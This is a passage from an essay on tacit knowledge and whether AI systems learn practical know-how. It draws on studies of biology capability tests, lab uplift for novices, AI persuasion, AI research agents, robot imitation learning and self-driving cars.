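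Printing the weights, then, doesn't make a network's competence technical in the sense Oakeshott needed. But what someone can learn from a statement depends on the learner. An experienced cook gets more from a recipe than a beginner does, and Collins's imagined robot could ride a bicycle using the formula that is useless to a child. Another computer can load a file of weights and have the whole competence in minutes. Oakeshott's defender might say that this computer has learned nothing from a statement and has only become a copy. That seems fair, but copying then passes on competence without a book or an apprenticeship, and Oakeshott's two categories have no place for it.

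### Animals, machines and communities

Researchers who study animal minds have faced a similar problem. Two of them might watch a bird recover its hidden food and agree about everything it did, but disagree about whether it remembers as people do. *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2024) proposes treating such disputes as questions about whether the animal's capacity and the human one belong to the same natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and not just in our vocabulary. Boyle (2020), in *Don't Ask*, counts artificial intelligence as part of the same field and defends such questions against researchers who would rather study mechanisms alone. Under this proposal, researchers studying a network would ask whether the causes of its successes and failures resemble those of a skilled person's.

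Other classifications divide knowledge differently. Heder and Paksi observe that animal knowledge doesn't fit theories that tie knowledge to propositions, because animals have no explicit language. *From task structures to world models* (2023) attributes "instrumental" knowledge to language models and contrasts it with "worldly" knowledge, which rests on an internal model of the world that people use to reason and plan. This contrast is independent of Oakeshott's, since a cook may have a detailed model of how egg behaves in a pan whether or not she can put any of it into words.

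In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) apply the labels to different parts of a larger system. They work with a computer memory that stores linked records, such as who taught whom, and can run in two ways. If it repairs every clash between records, a user can retrace any path exactly, but no path ranks above another. If it tolerates clashes, it gives roundabout paths less confidence and ranks direct ones higher, although nobody has stated this ranking. Repairing the clashes destroys this ranking. Chuma and colleagues therefore distinguish tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears when someone makes it fully explicit, as a pianist's fluency does when he attends to his fingers.

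Chuma and colleagues match the linked records in the machine's memory to Collins's relational tacit knowledge, and the memory's unstated rankings to the somatic kind. They say the machine lacks the collective kind, which belongs to the community that decides what is worth knowing. Their example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Somebody found it with an AI model in July 2026, and a brief calculation confirms it. But Chuma and colleagues report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than a solution normally would, and that the people who prompted the model sometimes can't answer questions about the result. They call such knowledge "rootless" because no human being holds it tacitly.

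The memory shows that a formal system can contain a ranking that full correction would erase. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, which engineers can inspect without disturbing them. Two of the four authors also work for a company that sells a version of the memory. It seems plausible that collective knowledge is located in the community, but this applies to people as much as to machines. A single physicist doesn't contain the standards of physics, although she can apply them. The relevant test for a network is whether it can also apply them and keep up when the community changes them.

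### Questions that evidence can bear on

The four views agree about much of what networks can do. They part on several questions that experiments and comparisons could help to answer.

1. Can a model trained only on text do things that practitioners know but haven't written about? Collins and Thorne predict that it can't. If it can, writing carries more of a practice than the writers meant to put into it.
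2. Does a network that learns from recordings of skilled movement pick up what the written instructions leave out? Success would mean that the limit Collins and Thorne describe is a limit of text, and that other kinds of example can get round it.
3. How well does a network cope when conditions change in ways its training data did not cover? Someone who thinks that networks have practical knowledge should expect them to adjust, while a network that relies on surface regularities will fail as the second roasting program did.
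4. Can researchers turn what a network has learned into a statement from which people can acquire the skill? If they could do this completely, the competence would be technical in Oakeshott's own sense. That would vindicate the rationalists, at least for that skill.
5. When networks and people perform alike, do similar mechanisms produce the performance? Turner gives a reason to doubt it, but only studies of what happens inside them can show how far they differ.
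6. Where practitioners' own judgement defines success, does a network need continuing contact with them? If it does, part of Oakeshott's case for apprenticeship survives. If a fixed test or a stored set of judgements serves just as well, the rationalist's confidence in method looks better founded.

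## How much know-how written text contains

Whether Collins and Thorne are right about unwritten knowledge depends on how much of a skill people put into writing unintentionally. One hypothesis is that they put in hardly any, so a model trained on text can learn only the part of a practice that people wrote down.

The other hypothesis is that skilled people leave traces of their skill in whatever they write. A good parodist can pick up a rhythm in a novelist's sentences that the novelist may never have noticed. A doctor's case notes show which question she asked next, though not why. One set of notes reveals little, but millions of them might contain a pattern that doctors couldn't state and that isn't in any textbook.

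### How a predictor finds what nobody wrote

Suppose a restaurant's cooks keep a log with 100 entries about hollandaise. Fifty entries mention that the kitchen was hot, and 40 of those also mention adding a splash of cold water. Of the other 50 entries, only five mention the water. No entry connects the water with the heat, and the cooks may not have noticed the connection.

A training program now has a network predict whether each entry will mention water. If its predictions don't depend on the heat, the network's best option is to give water a probability of 0.45 every time, which makes its average error, measured as −ln p, about 0.69. If it gives water a probability of 0.8 after a hot kitchen and 0.1 otherwise, the average error falls to about 0.41. Training therefore moves the network towards the second set of predictions. The network learns a regularity that nobody stated, and it would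 learn the same one if the splash of water were a superstition, because the log records only what the cooks do, not whether it helps.

The method works only if the log records both the circumstance and the response. If the cooks never mention the heat, the network is back at 0.69, unless the entries contain something correlated with heat, such as a date in July. If a cook judges the sauce by the drag on her whisk but writes only "took it off when ready", her entry will be the same whatever she was responding to, and a million more entries like it would not help the network learn what that was.

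In *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott describes a physician around 1900 who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not explain how. Two colleagues watched him for weeks before they realised he was reacting to a slight tremor in his patients' eyes. He didn't know about the tremor, so he could hardly have written it down, and his notes would have given a model trained on them the diagnoses without the sign that led to them.

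The first hypothesis is therefore too strong to hold for all text, because a predictor can learn things that no author stated. But the second holds only where the text records both what a skilled person responded to and how she responded. This is common when the activity is done in writing, such as programming or arguing by letter, and much less common in cooking or laboratory work.

### Answering questions about laboratory work

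Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tricks and habits that never get into published methods. Jasper Götting and colleagues tried to measure some of this practical knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Even with four statements, someone guessing at random would be right about once in 16 attempts.

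Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent on the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but not consult colleagues or language models. In the original 2025 study, the best model outscored 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

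Zhang and colleagues also included the test among several written tests they gave to ten novices from backgrounds such as English and philosophy. The novices scored 5.1 per cent on this one with only the internet and 27.7 per cent when they could use language models. On most of the tests with comparable data, the best model alone scored higher than the novices did with models.

The low score with the internet alone suggests that the answers were not easy to find online. The models may have pieced them together from scattered traces, which is the second hypothesis. But the answers may also have been in specialist papers that a philosophy graduate would not know to look for, and nobody can tell which without the training data.

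The test also cannot cover know-how that nobody can put into words, because an expert has to have stated the right answer before a response can be marked right or wrong. It can cover know-how that people seldom write down, including much of what a young scientist picks up from an older one. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one recent model's results on the test and treats them as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a project from start to finish. It uses only the text-only questions. Of the 279 questions in the full version it describes, 172 need an image, which gives some idea of how much laboratory troubleshooting begins with looking at something.

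### Novices in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people do laboratory work, not just answer questions about it, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked on five tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They were trained in safety and in using language models, but not in biology or how to use the equipment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

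The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). On the written test, novices had scored more than five times as high with models as without them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

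Other measures were more favourable to the models. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

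Biologists traditionally learn cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body) from a mentor, because it takes sterile habits and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it hard, but in their trial 55 per cent of the internet group and 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded without a mentor. Both groups could try again as often as they liked, and both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. For this task, a recorded demonstration and repeated attempts were often enough, without the continuous contact that Oakeshott thought necessary.

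### Why good answers may not lead to good work

By the time a question appears on a written test, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which facts matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice with a dish of unhealthy cells has to do this work herself before a model can help her. Doctors did it for MYCIN, but they had medical training. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph to one.

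Novices also have trouble recognising a bad answer. On one of the tasks, the models frequently got technical details wrong. People using models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. An experienced biologist might have caught the errors and still benefited from the rest of the advice, though even correct advice has to be carried out by hand.

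The heaviest users of the models did no better at cell culture than the others, so using the models more did not solve these problems. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Most of these difficulties arise between the model and the person using it. The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence about how much know-how the models had learned from text, since a skilled biologist might have got much more out of the same models. It is better evidence that a model's high test score does not predict what a beginner will be able to do with its help. The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. Later models may give more accurate advice and read photographs better, but a novice will still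 have to do the work by hand.

### Persuading people in writing

Persuasion by text message is a better test of the second hypothesis because everything the persuader responds to, and everything she does, is on the screen. It also seems to require social judgement that people do not usually learn from books. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which several leading models competed with human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

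The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn cash prizes. On average they moved opinion 8.3 points further than a control conversation about something else did. The models moved it 4.6 points further still. The models also beat canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. When asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by about 21 pence.

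Much of this lead came from speed. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas a model replied almost at once with nearly 300. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the models down and limited them to replies of human length. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. The slowed models and the coached debaters tied almost exactly. Across all the groups, how far opinion moved correlated strongly with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, and less strongly with the number of accurate ones. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

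The models won mainly by producing a great deal of information quickly, so winning doesn't show that they had a finer feel for people than a canvasser has. The tie may be better evidence of skill, since without their advantage in speed and length, the models still did as well in writing as some of the best debaters in the world after coaching.

Text alone doesn't fully explain this result, because developers also train such models on people's ratings of their replies. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that worked best in earlier experiments. That instruction is technical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense, which somebody discovered, wrote down and handed over. The human experts were typing to strangers, which was unfamiliar to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to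 face. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Research without research judgement

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied professional judgement in a field whose work is done almost entirely on computers. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and work unattended for days. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing.

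The agents handled all the engineering, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faults in rented computers and produced complete papers. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the more ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Their own final reviews listed many of the faults that the human experts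 considered most serious but gave minor faults about equal weight, much like Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but can't tell which one matters.

According to the written-residue hypothesis, a model can learn from text what reviewers object to because conferences publish large numbers of reviews. Researchers publish much less about giving up on one approach, or about why they kept going with another that looked just as bad. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote a scientist whom Collins had interviewed as saying that an article proves its authors did the work but contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". They add that colleagues talk about failures over lunch or at conferences, and that a laboratory loses some of this knowledge whenever a technician retires.

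Some of the agents' failures do not fit this explanation. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit that the agents had been given in writing, and both agents left more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. A lack of unwritten know-how can't explain why an agent broke a written rule. The agents may have been bad at keeping track of a long project, which could also explain some of their hasty decisions.

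Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, they saw nearly all the same faults.

A cleaner test, suggested by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, would be to train one model only on what worked in a scientific field and another on the failures as well, then compare them on the same tasks. If the second model were better at deciding when to abandon an approach, that would suggest the first lacked something scientists know but rarely publish.

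### Recording experts at work

If models lack some know-how only because nobody recorded it, people could record more of it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest filming laboratory procedures and using AI tools to collect failures from electronic notebooks and draft guides to common failures. They expect progress to be slow, partly because companies and research groups gain an advantage by keeping such knowledge to themselves.

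Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to learn more from records of experts' work than the experts could explain. They used typed conversations between mathematics tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Earlier researchers had collected these conversations and asked experienced teachers to write the reply they would have given. The earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and turned the answers into a three-step guide.

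1. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. They asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a list of steps.
2. They had GPT-4o write a second guide without seeing any conversations.
3. They recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and showed each of them one of the guides or none. Between 85 and 99 people in each group then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes in other conversations.
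4. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were.

Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the guide GPT-4o wrote without the conversations scored 0.48 below. Novices with the guide drawn from the conversations scored 0.09 above the experts, a difference too small to be meaningful. The conversations apparently contained something useful that was missing from both the experts' own explanation and the model's earlier training. Like the restaurant log, they record responses to particular circumstances, in this case a teacher's replies to a pupil's mistakes.

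The guide drawn from conversations made replies clearly more caring than the interview-based guide did, but not clearly more useful. Its steps included acknowledging the pupil's effort and finishing with encouragement, whereas the interview-based guide listed encouragement as one of many options. This difference can't fully explain the gain, because the guide written without conversations also had two such steps and helped no more than the interview-based one.

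The scoring is also a concern, even though Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample of replies and repeated the analysis with other models. In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote replies using the guide drawn from the conversations, and these scored higher than the experts' own. Since GPT-4o was imitating the experts, its higher scores may partly reflect a warm tone that language models use more than good teachers do.

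What the model extracted was also easy to state once somebody had looked for it. Any of the teachers could have said "praise the effort first". The study therefore shows that records can fill gaps in what experts think to mention, but not that records contain something nobody could put into words.

The method suited tutoring because the pupils and teachers were already writing to each other. In a laboratory or a clinic, somebody has to choose what to record, and may not know what the expert is responding to. A film of the physician with his syphilis patients might have caught the tremor in their eyes. A film of the cook would show her lifting the pan away, but recording the drag on her whisk would require a sensor in the handle.

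## What robots learn from human demonstrations

Bodily skill is a cleaner test than text of whether machines acquire practical knowledge from human examples, because engineers can record skilled movement in a form that a network can learn from directly. A language model that gives good advice may only be repeating what somebody wrote, but a robot that learns to fold a shirt from recordings of shirts being folded has learned from the performance rather than from a description of it. Knowing how to fold a shirt is also largely what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body. Anyone can judge whether the robot has succeeded by looking at the shirt, without relying on a verbal answer.

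### From the operator's hands to the network's weights

Most demonstrations of this kind come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Often she moves a pair of light mechanical arms, and the robot's arms copy her. A computer records the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the commands her movements produce, so she doesn't have to explain anything. Because she works through the robot, the recording already fits its body. With a film of her bare hands, an engineer would have to work out how the robot could do the same task with two grippers.

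*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes robots of this type, which the company Physical Intelligence uses for housework. Each has two arms with simple grippers, a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras. The network that controls them, also called π0.5, receives camera images, the robot's current configuration and an instruction such as "put away the dishes". It has to supply 18 or 19 numbers fifty times a second. These set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the base. Ordinary control software then drives the motors towards those targets.

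The basic training method is behaviour cloning:

1. The training program picks a moment from a recording and gives the network the images, joint positions and instruction from that moment.
2. The network predicts an action chunk, which is a short sequence of the commands that come next.
3. The program compares the prediction with what the operator did, and adjusts the weights to make her actual movements more probable.
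4. It repeats this for moments drawn from all the recordings. When the robot later works alone, it carries out some or all of a predicted chunk, takes new pictures and predicts again.

Learning from human demonstrations works like next-word prediction, except that the model predicts movements instead of words. Early in training, Black and colleagues even convert movements into tokens and mix them with text.

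Demonstrations are harder to learn from when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and a plate, and half the operators go 10 centimetres to the left of it while the other half go 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which takes the gripper straight into the mug. Training a network on Turner's apprentices, who made equally good sauces by different habits, would cause the same problem.

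π0.5 deals with this by a technique called flow matching. The training program blends each recorded chunk with random numbers, and the network learns how to change the blend so as to recover the recording. In use, it starts from random numbers alone and improves them in ten steps. One random start may lead to a movement round the left of the mug and another to a movement round the right.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, adds a way to handle variation in quality. To train on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, the researchers labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any stretches where the robot had made a mistake. Engineers can then ask the trained network for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The people who scored the recordings could give a folded shirt a 4 without having a rule for that score.

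### Why small errors grow

Small failure rates compound over a task with many steps. If each step fails independently 1 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the task, a robot completes all 100 steps of a task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Cutting the failure rate per step to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 90 per cent.

In practice the robot's errors aren't independent. A good operator rarely makes mistakes, so her recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot's gripper ends up a centimetre from where she would have put it, the next image differs slightly from anything in the training data. The next prediction is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the robot further from the situations she recorded.

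In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator got into. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

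J(network) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation of why the bound grows with the square of the task's length. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the network never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With ε at 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, within the bound's limits of 10 and 40. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps to lose afterwards. A network that recovered immediately after every mistake would lose an average of only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

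This is a worst case, and household robots evidently do better. At fifty commands a second, a five-minute task contains 15,000 commands. If any wrong command ruined the task, a robot that succeeded nine times out of ten could issue only about one wrong command in 140,000. It is much more likely that most small deviations do no harm or that the robot recovers from them. Action chunks also help, since a robot that predicts one second of commands at a time makes only 300 predictions in five minutes. But it doesn't use new pictures while it carries out a chunk, so longer chunks make it slower to react when a cup slips.

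### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which brings the demonstrator back after the first round of training.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the network trains on the recordings.
2. The network attempts the task, and the computer records the situations it gets into, including ones that no competent person would have reached.
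3. The demonstrator supplies the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Engineers add her answers to the earlier recordings, retrain the network on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

The training data come to cover the situations that the network meets. Under the paper's assumptions, at least one of the networks produced during training has an extra cost of at most about uTε′, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here T is the number of steps in the task, ε′ is an error rate in situations that the learning networks themselves got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake never sets the demonstrator back more than three steps, u is 3. With ε′ at 0.001, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 then only doubles the part that grows with length, from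 0.3 to 0.6.

The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. A cook can move a drifting whisk back to the middle of the pan, but she can't unscramble the eggs. After an irreversible mistake, u can be as large as T, which brings back the squared growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no method, not just behaviour cloning, can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if the learner can try the task and consult the demonstrator.

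DAgger fills a gap that Collins and Thorne don't mention in their account of unwritten knowledge. The demonstrator already knew how to recover from a bad position, but she never had to show it when she performed well, and a thousand more hours of smooth work might not have revealed it either. She needed to see where a learner went wrong, much as a master does with an apprentice.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

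Ross and colleagues' work passed peer review at an academic conference, and any mathematician can check the proofs. But evidence about robots doing housework comes largely from companies that design, run and score tests of their own robots. Google DeepMind and the humanoid robot maker Figure have built systems in much the same way as Physical Intelligence, starting from networks already trained on pictures and text. The results below are Physical Intelligence's own claims.

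Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. They then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the data, having them put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The score for each task was roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten attempts, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50 per cent. Black and colleagues report consistent success, though the scores might be lower if only fully completed tasks counted.

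They also tested versions of the network in mock homes, each trained on the same number of different examples but drawn from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on all 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves, so it had apparently learned something about clearing up that didn't depend on training in that particular kitchen.

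In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the network's examples came from sources other than the 400 hours, including robots fixed to tables and captioned pictures from the web. Leaving out the other robots' data made the robot much worse at housework. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the housework, but it did make the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. The test can't establish that the skill of handling things came from the movements and only the names of things from the web, because even the version without web data started from the weights of a model that had already learned from web pictures and text, and its recordings carried written labels such as "pick up the pillow".

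Still, the words left out a good deal. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the robot should grasp the handle, and that it is hard to describe what a cleanly folded T-shirt looks like. They therefore had another network generate pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, and gave the robot both the pictures and the words.

A person can also coach the robot aloud through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Engineers can then train the network on the coach's instructions so that it chooses the steps by itself. The coach can teach the technique in words only because the robot can already carry out each instruction.

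Ai and colleagues claim that a robot never trained to fold laundry folded a T-shirt by using what its network had learned on other robots. It did so as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling the same machine. Those operators knew how to fold a shirt but were new to doing it with that robot, so matching them was easier than it sounds. But if the result holds up, the network must have learned more than a sequence of joint movements, because a different body needs different movements.

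### Practice after imitation

A robot trained only by imitation is unlikely to become faster or more reliable than the people it copies. *π*0.6* (2025), another Physical Intelligence paper, describes Recap, a method in which the robot learns from the original demonstrations, from corrections a person makes when it is going wrong, and from its own attempts at making espresso drinks, folding varied laundry and assembling boxes.

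To learn from an attempt, the training program must identify which actions helped. It compares results with a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt will turn out from a given moment. An action that leads to a better result than the estimate has a positive advantage. The network receives information about advantage during training, so that engineers can later have it produce the better actions. On some of the harder tasks, this method more than doubled the work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved failures. People still had to judge the results, intervene and set up the next attempt.

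These gains fit quite well with Polanyi's view that a pupil has to discover part of a skill for himself. But some of what the robot gained by practice may have been missing from the demonstrations only because the demonstrators lacked it too, since people usually work more slowly and awkwardly through a robot than with their own hands.

### What the recordings leave out

Black and colleagues list camera images and the robot's configuration as the network's observations, and Ai and colleagues give a similar list. Neither list includes touch. The network does get some information about force indirectly, since a gripper that stops before it has fully closed is probably holding something. But the robot has to see a wet plate begin to slide, which a person would feel.

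Many teleoperators can't feel the plate either. An operator who watches through the robot's cameras and gets no sense of touch from its grippers is responding to much the same information that the computer saves. The recording may then be fairly complete, but it shows her operating a robot, which is a cruder skill than using her hands. If a good cook made hollandaise this way, the data would lack the drag on the whisk, and she would also have had to make the sauce without feeling it. The lack of touch probably matters less for laundry than for cooking or surgery.

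The cameras also don't record what the operator was paying attention to. If a sauce changes colour just as the steam thickens, the recording shows both, and a network could learn to respond to either. Networks that learned different cues would act alike until the cues stopped appearing together, just as the two roasting programs agreed until the butcher changed his prices. Ai and colleagues also train on videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint. These show roughly which way she was facing, but she may have been looking at the pan while listening for the timer.

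Even with these gaps, the recordings contain information that written instructions leave out, and networks can use it. That supports the suspicion that the limit Collins and Thorne describe is a limit of text. It doesn't support the stronger claim that no rules could capture the skill, because Collins thinks people could in principle spell out bodily knowledge. He expects the real difficulty to come when people use a bodily skill in social settings, and his standard example is traffic.

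### Driving as a test of old predictions

Hubert Dreyfus and Collins are both said to have argued that computers could not drive, but they gave different reasons, and one's reasons have held up better than the other's.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, follow a driver through five stages of skill. The novice changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner goes by the sound of the engine, which she had to learn from examples because words don't describe it well enough. On a slip road, the competent driver works out whether she is going too fast. The proficient driver feels that she is but must still decide what to do, and the expert slows down without deliberating. They guess that an expert driver can distinguish roughly 50,000 typical situations, about as many as the types of position a chess master can recognize. They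 conclude that the expert isn't following rules, and that a program built from the rules she states will be competent at best.

This is a good argument against using an expert system to drive, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns from examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the expert's brain gradually sorts situations into finer groups, each with its own response, and training can make a network do something similar. But according to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, Dreyfus held that skill depends so deeply on having a body that machine learning couldn't produce expertise either.

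Dreyfus and Dreyfus also think that a learner becomes proficient only through emotional involvement, because good and bad experiences then strengthen some responses and weaken others. But a training program can strengthen and weaken a self-driving car's responses even though the car has no feelings, and their account doesn't show why feelings are needed as well. Their claim that an expert has stored the actual outcomes of thousands of situations is more plausible. Behaviour cloning lacks many of these outcomes, since a recording of good driving shows that the driver braked in time but not what would have happened if she had braked late.

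Collins's argument was about knowing how to act among other people. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post about his 2010 book, explains that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge. The unspoken conventions of traffic vary with place, time and culture, and on this account only human beings can know them. For example, when to edge into a busy roundabout depends on what local drivers expect. Collins has said that there was "no prophecy" in the book and that some genius might explain the social tomorrow, but he didn't expect anyone to reach that explanation by building gradually on existing knowledge.

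Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and later extended it to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. The Chinese company Baidu runs similar services, including one in Wuhan. These cars handle ordinary traffic, so the prediction that computers would never drive was wrong. Their success comes only partly from learning from human drivers, because companies combine trained networks with detailed maps, extra sensors and software that engineers wrote. The companies also choose where the cars operate, and remote staff can send guidance to a car that gets stuck.

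Dreyfus's argument survives only in the claim that computers don't drive as people do. A person can learn to drive in dozens of hours and then drive in a town that nobody has mapped for her. She can also use what she understands about things other than driving. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a human driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would have got out to look for her.

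More of Collins's argument holds, although progress came by the kind of steps he thought wouldn't be enough. Collins (2021) argues in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* that machines often seem socially competent because people repair their mistakes without noticing. A calculator converts a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres, and the user rounds it to 175 because she knows that nobody's height is fixed to a tenth of a millimetre. Other road users may also be repairing mistakes when they wave a hesitant driverless taxi through or steer around it. Human drivers repair one another's mistakes too, so the relevant comparison is how much more help the taxis need. Companies could measure part of this by counting how often remote staff have to step in and checking whether that number falls as the cars gain experience of a city.

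Traffic conventions also change in response to the cars. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* argues that technologies create new rules as well as following old ones. If pedestrians find that a driverless taxi always stops for them, they may start stepping out in front of it, and older recordings of traffic will no longer show how people behave. Human drivers will learn to expect this as they drive, but a network with fixed weights will keep responding as it was trained to until its engineers retrain it on new recordings.

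## Whether learned competence carries over to new situations

A good driver soon adjusts to relevant changes in a familiar situation, for example by slowing down when pedestrians start stepping out in front of driverless taxis. Such adjustments distinguish competence from reliance on a surface regularity, because the two produce the same results as long as conditions stay as they were in training.

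A cook could show the difference in several situations. She might have to use duck eggs for the first time. She might learn that a guest is allergic to eggs, a small change that makes her usual answer wrong. Or her sauce might begin to split, and she would have to recover from her own mistake. A learner that relies on a surface regularity may manage the duck eggs, since treating them like hens' eggs mostly works. The allergic guest is a harder test, because almost everything about the situation still suggests making hollandaise.

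### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne used a puzzle named after an American game show host, Monty Hall. He shows a contestant three boxes, one containing a car and the others goats. She chooses box A. Hall, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should accept. Her first choice had a one in three chance of being right, and since Hall can always find a goat to reveal, that chance hasn't changed. Box B therefore has the car two times in three.

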